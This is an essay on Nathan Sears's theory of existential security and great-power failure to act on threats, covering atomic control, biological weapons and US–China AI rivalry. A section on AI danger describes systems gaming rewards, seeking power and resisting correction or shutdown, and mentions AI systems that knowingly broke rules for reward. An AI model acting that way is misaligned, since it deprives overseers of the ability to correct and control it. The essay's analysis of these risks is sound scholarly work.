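# Nathan Alexander Sears on artificial intelligence, great-power rivalry and the security of humanity

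## Existential security: humanity as the thing to be protected

Nathan Alexander Sears (1987–2023) was a Canadian scholar of international relations who studied why states fail to act together against dangers that could end civilization or kill everyone. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto, defending his thesis in October 2022. During his studies, he spent a year as a fellow in the foresight division of Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. He died in Montréal in March 2023, just after presenting his finished theory at the International Studies Association conference (described in *Two meetings*, in the journal Global Policy). When Global Policy published a forum on his work later that year, Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) noted in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* that his 2020 article was still the most cited in its series for early-career researchers.

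Sears studied what he called anthropogenic existential threats, dangers of human origin that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Researchers had written a good deal about how large and how likely such catastrophes might be, but much less about what it would mean to be secure against them. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with the field's first explicit definition of security, which he based on securitization theory.

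### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed securitization theory in the 1990s and set it out with Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book. They kept the idea that security concerns survival, but asked how something comes to count as a danger. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of terrorism, which since September 2001 has served to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and several wars. Road accidents kill far more people every year, but societies accept those deaths as given.

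Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, usually someone in a position of authority, names a referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. The actor then identifies a threat to it, warns that delay will be fatal, and proposes measures outside the normal rules. This securitizing move succeeds when the relevant audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite, accepts both the threat and the measures. Eroukhmanoff (2018), in *Securitisation Theory*, traces this sequence in the French response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists, called the destruction of Islamic State a necessity, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The move succeeded, and in the months that followed France stepped up its strikes in Syria and its security forces used controversial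 new powers at home.

Securitization theory does not settle whether a threat is real, and its founders mostly regarded securitization with suspicion. Wæver preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency talk frees governments from the rules that normally bind them. Sears used the theory, which had been a tool for criticism, to recommend securitization. Other critics of the Copenhagen scholars had argued that the climate crisis is grave enough to deserve securitizing. But when Sears presented his idea to Belfield's colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in May 2020, it set off a long argument about whether emergency politics would bring cooperation or serve as cover for illegitimate policies. That argument led to a draft paper disagreeing with him.

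Scale was also a problem. The Copenhagen scholars had expected most securitization to happen at the middle level of world politics, where states and other collective units face one another. States easily cast each other as threats, but someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) returned to what happens above the middle level and introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state and which can give many smaller conflicts a common frame. The Cold War provided such a frame for each of its two blocs, and the Global War on Terror later provided one for a time.

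The referent object of a macrosecuritization need not be humanity, and it seldom has been. Buzan and Wæver found attempts to securitize on behalf of humanity, over nuclear annihilation and later over the environment. But they concluded, in a passage that Lewis-Jones quotes in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, that the system level had so far "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale". In his thesis, Sears tries to explain this poor record.

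### The framework of 2020

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a framework for security policy in which the referent object, or thing to be protected, is humankind and the core value is its survival. The framework prioritizes existential threats that humans create over natural ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Its means of protection are comprehensive capabilities, a term broad enough to include science, public health and diplomacy as well as armed forces. The modes of protection, or ways of using those means, are mutual restraint, in which states together hold back from what could destroy them all, and resilience, in which societies prepare to withstand what restraint fails to prevent. The actors are nation-states and global political institutions, and the time frame spans generations, so the policy also protects people not yet born.

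Two older frameworks offered competing definitions of security. National security takes the state as its referent object, rival states as the main threat and military strength as the main remedy. Human security arose as a reaction to it. The United Nations Human Development Report of 1994, which *Progressive and regressive securitisation* quotes, called for a move "from security through armaments to security through human development", and from the defence of territory towards food and employment. Sears thought both frameworks had serious limitations for existential threats. The problem with human security is largely one of scale, because its referent object is the individual, and a country that fed and employed all its citizens could still lose them all in a nuclear war.

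Sears went further, warning that treating existential threats as matters of national security could make them worse. The security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations, describes one way this could happen. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbours cannot tell whether it plans to attack, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. If the weapons could end civilization, each round of arming also increases the danger to people outside the dispute. Lewis-Jones finds this pattern in nuclear deterrence, where governments protect the state by preparing for a war that humanity might not survive.

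The framework's weakness is that it relies on the same nation-states whose habits Sears blamed for the danger, and on global institutions that those states control. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applied the framework to nuclear weapons and concluded that it will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. Belfield drew a similar lesson from Sears, that a nation can survive only if humanity does. Appealing to national interest is probably the most practical way to persuade a foreign ministry, but a government that protects humanity for the nation's sake has a reason to stop as soon as the nation seems to gain more by acting alone.

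### Why the old forms of protection no longer fit

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears (2021) argued that the material facts of destruction had changed so much that national security could no longer keep nations safe. He based his case on this change rather than on a moral appeal to put humanity first. He worked within historical security materialism, a theory that the political scientist Daniel Deudney had developed and whose vocabulary echoes Marx. Whereas Marx began from the forces of production, this theory begins from the "forces of destruction", the means of doing violence and damage that exist in a given period. These forces determine which "modes of protection" can work, and therefore which political units, structures and doctrines can keep people safe.

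Sears then compared the present forces of destruction with the arrangements that states still rely on. States protect themselves through war, military force and the balance of power, in which they match a rival's strength so that nobody can dominate. They remain separate nations under anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above them. Their doctrines are self-help, in which each state looks after itself, and power politics, in which strength decides outcomes. These arrangements rest on the assumption that a state becomes safer by becoming stronger than others, but relative strength does not help against a catastrophe that destroys both winner and loser. Sears called this new condition survival interdependence and concluded that "security" now has to mean the survival of humanity.

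The following illustration, which is not Sears's own, applies the argument to AI. Suppose two rival states are building AI systems, and any sufficiently capable system might escape its makers' control and cause global harm. An army cannot stop that danger at the border, because it may begin in a laboratory at home. A state following balance-of-power logic would match its rival's programme, but this would add a second possible source of disaster. Self-help fails too, since a state that halts its own programme remains exposed to the other's. Restraint lowers the danger substantially only if both states practise it.

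The illustration assumes that the danger threatens the owner of the AI systems too. If the systems stay obedient and the worry is instead what a hostile government would do with them, a lead over that government does offer protection, at least for a while, and the balance of power makes sense again. Whether Sears's argument applies to AI therefore depends on which danger is larger, and people who disagree about that will disagree about nearly everything that follows.

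Nuclear weapons raise a different difficulty. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears, describes a trade-off in which deterrence is widely thought to make major war rarer but makes any eventual war far more destructive. Leaders and citizens today get most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries and later generations. A mode of protection can therefore look sensible in any given year and still be ruinous over a century. The intergenerational time frame matters so much to Sears's framework because much of the contradiction he described cannot be seen without it. With the benefits and harms divided this way, the contradiction by itself also gives governments little incentive to change.

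### Who counts as humanity, and who speaks for it

Hobson and Corry, both admirers, wrote the most searching criticism of the framework. They start from the claim that existential security is itself a securitizing move, in which Sears constructed "humanity" as a thing to protect rather than simply noticing that it needed protection. People have fought for centuries over who counts as part of humanity, and those with power have often classed others as savages, closer to nature than to themselves. Even an inclusive definition treats billions of people as one vulnerable population, which hides how unequally they are exposed to extreme dangers and how few of them produce those dangers.

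Hobson and Corry also object that Sears replaced the theory's threats with risks. A threat is direct and looming, with a plain causal chain from source to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that might make some future harm possible. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat is gone. But the conditions that make harm possible are everywhere and never go away, so measures against them can spread without limit. Their cautionary example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

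Some evidence from AI policy suggests that the choice between the words "threat" and "risk" goes with a choice of policy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined a small sample of twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical and scientific organizations and the media. It found both talk of threats, which identified concrete adversaries and legitimized extraordinary measures, and talk of risks, which led to preventive steps within ordinary regulation. The objection applies more strongly to some of Sears's cases than to others, however. A nuclear arsenal on alert is a threat by any definition, while climate change or an AI system not yet built fits the description of a risk much better.

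Another doubt concerns moving the theory from the state to the planet. Sears held that the logic of security is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content", so the rest of the theory still works when the referent object changes. But Wæver saw that logic as a product of history. He took it from how governments spoke about national sovereignty after the Second World War, and it came with a division between us and them. A securitization of all humanity has no obvious "them" unless somebody supplies one. Hobson and Corry fear that it would extend national security practices to a planetary scale, and they ask whether national security is really obsolete or whether scholars merely wish it were. The weak record that Buzan and Wæver described gives them some support, as does *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European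 Union and China. It treats warnings of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves that win attention and resources, but finds that securitization theory offers little insight into what different systems of government then do with them.

Hobson and Corry's last worry is that whoever defines humanity and chooses how to save it will hold something close to sovereign power. They expect existing hierarchies to decide who that will be, and they foresee a "global security elite" whose own interests are treated as everyone's. Sears's preference for mutual restraint over force is a partial safeguard, but it does not settle who decides when restraint has failed.

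Sears had made part of this criticism himself three years earlier. In September 2020 he sent Belfield an article on white apocalyptic visions and wrote that it had made him notice, among other things, that the authors in his own bibliographies were "mostly white Anglo men like myself". He wrote that the question was "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference in the aim of 'creating humanity'". He added that different communities may prioritize different threats and imagine different responses, so any talk of a global priority needs a truly global discussion.

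That concedes the charge about "humanity" almost entirely. The phrase "creating humanity" even implies that a theorist makes the referent object, and the remark about different communities also casts doubt on the framework's ranking of threats. Sears conceded nothing on whether risks can stand in for threats or whether the logic of security still applies at the larger scale. He also continued the project, and his thesis two years later still treats humankind as the thing to be secured. A global discussion would restrain the powerful few only if it had some influence over the states that own the means of destruction. Sears asked which states those are in a 2021 paper, and Belfield reports that his answer was the United States, Russia and China.

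## Why great powers fail to act on threats to humanity

Since the 1940s, scientists and statesmen have repeatedly warned that some human invention could end civilization, and governments have usually carried on much as before. Sears tried to explain why in his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2022). He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which an actor with "a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy on an issue" presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not do enough to reduce or neutralize the danger.

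Under this definition, governments have not failed if they ignore a warning from someone who isn't credible, or if they don't act on one that proposes no remedy. But macrosecuritization has failed if governments fully accept a warning, and even sign a declaration saying so, while the danger remains as large as before.

### From a warning to a rivalry

Sears's explanation starts from international anarchy. No political body has the authority and the means to protect humanity as a government protects its nation, so the great powers collectively decide what happens. Lewis-Jones makes a similar point about nuclear disarmament, though he also credits Mexico for its role in the 1967 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. The treaty shows that smaller states can act for the sake of human survival, but it did not eliminate any American or Soviet warheads.

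Two security narratives compete within the great powers. In humanity securitization, the technology or hazard itself threatens humanity, and the remedy is shared restraint. In national securitization, a rival threatens the nation, and the remedy is to stay ahead. People can sincerely hold either view of the same invention, but the two views lead to opposite policies. Telling a rival about a new weapon, for example, may be sensible if the weapon itself is the threat, but it looks like treason to those who see the rival as the threat.

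The great powers can reach a consensus when humanity securitization prevails among them. When national securitization prevails, each puts its own power first, and macrosecuritization fails because they fear "the Other" more than the existential threat. Success is hard to achieve because persuading one government is not enough. A government that wants restraint has a strong reason to change its mind if its rival is bent on winning.

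### What decides between the narratives

Sears named the stability of the distribution of power as one of three variables that decide which narrative prevails. A government can more safely bind itself if it expects its position to last, and has more to fear from a rival it expects to overtake it. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb was unstable in this way. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that in September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They saw this as a reason to share scientific information, because secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. An official more worried about Moscow could have used the same forecast to argue for building up a lead while it lasted.

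A government's conclusion depends partly on who is making the argument at home. Sears's second variable is the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, the people and organizations that try to persuade whichever audience the state must satisfy. By the end of 1945, American atomic scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control, and their new prestige led the press and government to listen to them. Soviet physicists had no free press or elected legislature to which they could make a similar case.

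The last variable is what political leaders believe about threats. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines the history of the bomb. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, many politicians joined leading scientists in calling for international control or even world government, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. The summary connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people disagree about how dangerous a technology is while it is new, and by the time they agree, society has organized itself around the technology and it is hard to remove. If that is right, leaders tend to form the beliefs that Sears's theory requires when it is already late to act on them.

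### Atomic energy, 1942–1946

The thesis examines three cases at length: the control of atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence. Atomic energy is the clearer failure of the two historical cases, although officials took some radical proposals seriously. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Bohr foresaw an arms race and thought international control was the only way to avoid it, but did not explain how such control would work.

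Zaidi and Dafoe describe how later plans filled in the details. In November 1945 Bush proposed moving in stages, starting with exchanges of scientific information, then moving to inspections, and ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line on the bomb, but he adopted a modified version of Bush's plan in December after realizing that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

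The most detailed American plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone could not work, because nations would still own the dangerous facilities. They proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissionable raw material and run every activity with a military use. Nations could operate power plants with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The Authority would spread its own facilities among several countries so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in phases. Few official plans have come closer to giving humanity securitization an institutional form.

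Then the government gave the plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." The speech used the language of humanity securitization, but Baruch had changed the plan's terms. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. He also insisted that the plan begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process partway through and lose little.

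Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered an equally one-sided plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Historians believe that Moscow made the offer as propaganda and expected a refusal, and by the middle of the year the Americans were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. That December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The world had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947 and more than ten thousand nuclear weapons by 1959.

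This history fits Sears's theory closely, but it may not be a good test of it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined" because the two governments had very different expectations, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. The balance of power was shifting, hawks were in charge of the American proposal, and the Soviet leader never considered international control, so all three of Sears's variables made agreement less likely. The case cannot show which of them mattered most, or whether any one would have been enough.

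### Biological weapons, 1968–1972

The Biological Weapons Convention is supposed to be an example of the opposite result. In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

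Conditions for an agreement on biological weapons were better than they had been for one on atomic weapons in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity and were trying to improve relations, and Nixon had decided that his country could do without biological weapons. Their military value was also doubtful. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organization, notes that people have historically regarded them as indiscriminate because nobody can control them. A disease could spread to the attacker's own troops, so renouncing biological weapons meant giving up less than renouncing atomic bombs would have.

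The convention also required much less of governments than the Baruch Plan would have. It created no inspectorate, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where both superpowers kept their vetoes. Inspection and the veto had caused the hardest disputes of 1946, and the negotiators of 1972 reached consensus largely by avoiding both issues.

In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield asks whether the convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. The objection is strong because it uses Sears's own standard. If success means that states respond enough to reduce the danger, the convention failed for at least its first two decades. One could reply that the United States destroyed its stockpile and that the treaty forced the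 Soviet programme into hiding, but a secret programme is harder to negotiate over than an open one.

Soviet cheating also exposes a problem with how the theory identifies consensus. Soviet diplomats endorsed a treaty in the name of all mankind while other parts of the state prepared for germ warfare against a rival. Anyone judging only from speeches and signatures would have concluded that humanity securitization had prevailed in Moscow. To apply the theory properly, researchers need to know what governments do in secret, which often becomes clear only decades later.

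### What ten cases can show

Sears sets his detailed studies within a wider comparison of ten attempts at macrosecuritization. Four concern nuclear weapons: international control of atomic energy, non-proliferation, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the planet. The other six concern biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and artificial intelligence.

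Readers of the thesis count the successes differently. Belfield writes that the great powers agreed on the need for extraordinary action over nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not over atomic energy, climate change, nuclear prohibition, artificial intelligence or biodiversity loss. He does not mention ozone. Another reader adds the ozone hole, which makes four successes out of ten cases instead of three, but describes the group as at best partly successful.

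Ten cases is a small sample, and they cover only six separate hazards, because four involve the same weapons and two involve the climate. Sears also coded the outcomes himself. He explains success by great-power consensus, but when the great powers own the dangerous capabilities, their agreement to act is a large part of success, which makes the two hard to code separately. A scholar who already knows how a case ended may find it easy to see consensus in the successes and rivalry in the failures.

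The comparison still shows that failure is common but not inevitable. Zaidi and Dafoe's approach to the Baruch Plan is probably better for identifying causes. They treat that episode as a single observation that one large shock could have changed, so they look for evidence in the decisions people made along the way.

The theory also explains some of the failures poorly. National securitization can explain why states would not give up nuclear weapons, but it is hard to identify a rival that would explain a government's failure to protect biodiversity. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation that does not depend on an enemy. They studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policy makers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" existential threats. Leaders who come to see a danger as a permanent feature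 of the world can acknowledge it for decades without treating it as an emergency.

### Cooperation between enemies

Belfield's other objection is that the ten cases leave out the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming warheads. He suggests that this control is an excellent example of great-power consensus. In May 1972, a month after the biological weapons treaty opened for signature, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to two missile-defence sites. The agreement lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

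The reasoning behind this treaty is more awkward for Sears than the signing itself. If one side could block a retaliatory strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other side would build more missiles to get through its defences. Each government therefore had a national interest in leaving its own population exposed, provided the other did too, and neither had to stop regarding the other as the threat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a similar appeal for the states that already had nuclear weapons, since they could keep them while other signatories had to forgo them.

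Sears could fairly answer that the missile treaty managed the danger without removing it, since both countries kept enough warheads to destroy each other. But his definition covers responses that reduce a danger as well as those that neutralize it. Agreements that rivals made out of fear and self-interest may account for a good part of the progress states have made. The theory would be more convincing if Sears argued that national securitization rules out some kinds of cooperation, such as giving up a decisive weapon, but allows others.

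### Do the narratives matter?

Realists, who explain international politics by power and national interest, would object to Sears that states talk about each other as threats because they are already rivals, and that changing the talk would not change the rivalry. Florian Rabitz's theory of technology regulation gives this objection some support. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, proposes that uncertainty and the distribution of material capacities create a severe collective action problem for new technologies, in which states cannot secure gains that would benefit them all. He expects the problem to ease with time, but the technology becomes locked in meanwhile.

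A good test of the realist view is a case where the narrative changed but the balance of power did not. American policy in 1945 and 1946 comes close. While the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, Byrnes moved from a hard line to a cooperative plan, and within months the administration had lost hope in cooperation again. The distribution of power can hardly explain both changes. But Byrnes moved because the bomb was not winning him concessions, which is the kind of calculation a realist would expect. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that support from realists may be crucial for international control to become policy. The episode suggests that officials had real choices, but it gives much less reason to think that they acted out of fear for humanity.

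Realists also explain the difference between the two historical cases by saying that states gave up the weapon they needed least. This fits the United States well, since it kept its nuclear arsenal, but not the Soviet Union, which built biological weapons despite having a huge nuclear arsenal.

Lewis-Jones attributes the failure to disarm to states' sense of their own identity. He draws on the idea of ontological security, a state's need to keep that sense stable, as distinct from its need for physical safety. Nuclear powers have come to depend on their weapons psychologically as well as militarily, a dependence that the writers Robert Jay Lifton and Richard Falk called "nuclearism" in 1982. Disarmament threatens these states' identity, so their governments cling to deterrence despite the danger. Lewis-Jones sees a possible way out because the weapons also conflict with these states' image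 of themselves at home as decent societies.

On Sears's account, better relations between rivals should open the way to giving up nuclear weapons, whereas Lewis-Jones's explanation implies that states would stay attached to the weapons even after the rivalry faded. In the 1990s Washington and Moscow were on their best terms in half a century. They made deep cuts, as Sears would expect, but each kept thousands of warheads and neither seriously planned to give up the rest, which favours Lewis-Jones. His explanation is weaker for 1946, when the United States had possessed the bomb for less than a year and the Soviet Union did not yet have one. Neither country had had time to build an identity around nuclear weapons, and their fear of each other was already enough to defeat the plans for controlling them.

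## Artificial intelligence and the rivalry of the United States and China

Artificial intelligence is the third long case study in Sears's thesis, and the only one still unfolding when he wrote. He began it in 2014, the year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human abilities and may escape human control. Sears counted AI among the failures of macrosecuritization. According to *Against Aschenbrenner*, he held that governments had securitized AI as a technology for national supremacy.

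### What Sears said about AI

Sears also made AI and climate change the cases for the final session of a University of Toronto course, *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics* (Sears, 2021). The syllabus listed "technological loss-of-control" and "great power responsibility" among the session's key concepts. One recommended reading, Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, is about the risk that militaries competing for superiority will lose control of new technologies. Students had to discuss how great-power politics makes existential risks worse and how it might ease them.

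In a conference paper of the same year, Sears proposed identifying great powers by whether their national capabilities amount to an existential threat to humanity. Scholars usually judge by armies, wealth or status. He called these capabilities the "forces of total destruction" and assessed those of China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in relation to nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States met the standard. He concluded that the international system has several poles, and that these three states bear a special responsibility for managing the dangers they create.

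AI is the hardest of the three threats to measure this way. Researchers can estimate how many warheads or how much carbon dioxide a country produces, but in 2021 nobody had an AI system that could endanger humanity, so a ranking of states on AI had to rest on what they might build.

In another paper, Sears discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations in a universe that probably contains many. He suggested an "anarchy-technology dilemma", in which intelligent species learn how to destroy themselves before they build the political institutions to prevent it. If he was right, how fast a technology develops matters as much as how powerful it is, which makes AI worrying.

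By early 2023 Sears was proposing a paper on AI alone. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield gives its title as *Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, with a subtitle that mentions "superintelligence" and "doomsday machine" scenarios. The main title echoes John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, a realist book that Sears assigned to his students. His intended argument about either scenario is unknown.

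### The argument in steps

Sears did not set out his argument about AI as a list. The following reconstruction draws on his thesis and papers:

1. Advanced AI may threaten the survival of humanity.
2. Only the great powers can restrain its development.
3. The great powers treat AI mainly as a contest for national power.
4. A government that sees AI this way puts a lead over its rival before restraint.
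5. Therefore the great powers fail to govern AI together, and the danger remains.

### How dangerous is advanced AI?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain how AI could become a threat without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Developers can see what a system does but know little about why, so they can't be sure that a system that behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources, and a system can't reach its goal once someone has switched it off. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, even if it bore humans no ill will.

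Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, forty percent put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or more. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans, by hypothesis, cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and they point to recent AI systems that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. Those incidents make the mechanism more believable but don't show that it would lead to extinction.

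The first premise is only that AI *may* threaten humanity, so this disagreement does not refute it. But the disagreement weakens the case for restraint inside governments, because a leader who thinks the danger is science fiction has nothing to weigh against the fear of a rival. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*. Harry Truman was probably more open to the case for restraint, because he was at least half persuaded of the danger of the atomic bomb.

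### Who could restrain it?

Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it a great power in Sears's sense, but Russia is not a leader in frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Rendall and colleagues place only China and the United States at the forefront. Sears's test identifies states that could destroy humanity by some means, which are not necessarily the states that could restrain a particular technology. For frontier AI, the second premise should name only China and the United States. Russia still matters when AI is combined with nuclear weapons, because the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

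An agreement between the United States and China may not be enough in the long run. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives its much smaller government some say over who can build frontier systems. A 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Better algorithms will probably let more of them work with ordinary hardware, so a two-country agreement could control frontier development for a time but later need many more members.

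Private companies are a bigger problem for Sears's theory, which is about states. In 1946 the United States government owned the bombs and the plants that made them. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, distinguishes AI from earlier strategic technologies partly because it depends on private firms. Sears's theory does include companies as domestic actors that try to persuade the state, and they have been active in doing so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon's advice to the government that open markets and "technological dynamism" best serve national security. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

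Companies also decide what to build and when to release it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including one from China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks within set limits. The governments at the summit promised nothing as specific. Governments can still overrule companies. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of the largest models to report their training and test results, though Trump revoked it in January 2025. The second premise is therefore right that governments have the final say, but a government that depends on a few firms for its lead will find it hard to use that authority against them.

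### Two narratives in Washington and Beijing

American officials have long described AI as a contest. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, warned that America's technological predominance "is under threat", a warning quoted in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). The commission's 2019 report mentions China 696 times, according to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*.

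The same study compares that report with Biden's executive order. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. Different parts of the same government thus described AI very differently. But the order also presented AI as a matter of national security, so it was hardly an example of humanity securitization. In the study's sample, humanity appears as the thing to protect mainly in statements by scientists.

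China also has a national narrative about AI. In 2017 its government published a plan for AI that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* treats as a major step towards becoming a global technology superpower. Yet Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Public conduct is weak evidence, as the secret Soviet germ programme showed, but on present evidence the third premise fits the United States better than China. Still, one country racing may be enough to draw in the other. Rendall and his co-authors fear that China will feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

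American chip policy fits neither of the two security narratives in Sears's theory well. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on sales of advanced chips to China, and it has allowed the American company Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips there under certain conditions. A government that saw Chinese AI as a mortal danger would be unlikely to supply the hardware, and one that feared AI itself would not want more of it anywhere. The simplest explanation is commercial, since governments treat AI as a business much of the time.

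### Does a national framing rule out restraint?

Sears's two narratives leave out officials who regard AI itself as a threat to the nation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a state that fears AI will help terrorists make biological weapons, and so requires its developers to limit what their models can do in biology. The state does this to protect itself, but the rule also makes other countries safer.

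Measures against a rival can also have this effect. The United States might order companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, to stop China from copying them. The same protections would keep the weights from terrorists. But the study warns that a country about to fall decisively behind might attack its rival's data centres. The fourth premise is therefore too broad if it covers every appeal to national security. Limiting it to cases where officials see the rival as the main threat would make it more convincing.

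The narrower claim has good support. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for safety research, draw money and staff away from it, and encourage secrecy. It would also make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together on safety. Governments may disagree about which systems are safe, and the least cautious one could then decide the outcome for everybody.

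Rivalry isn't the only thing that could have this result. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. AI companies climb a ladder in the dark, and each rung brings five times as much money, but nobody knows where the top is, and if anybody reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. A company that cares little about the future may be tempted to climb another rung even if it has no competitors. If so, better relations between Washington and Beijing would remove one reason to take the risk but leave another.

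### Warnings and summits, 2023–2025

A failure to govern AI together would not by itself prove Sears right, because AI is also harder to count than missiles, and states may hesitate to sign agreements they can't verify. Governments' statements and actions on AI since his death are a better test.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with many researchers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* classes the statement as macrosecuritization because it presented AI as the threat and humanity as what needed protection. But it proposed no specific measure, and Sears counts a macrosecuritization as a failure only if someone has proposed a way to escape the threat. An open letter that March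 had come closer to meeting this condition by asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Governments did not impose the pause, and the danger it was meant to reduce remained, as the theory predicts.

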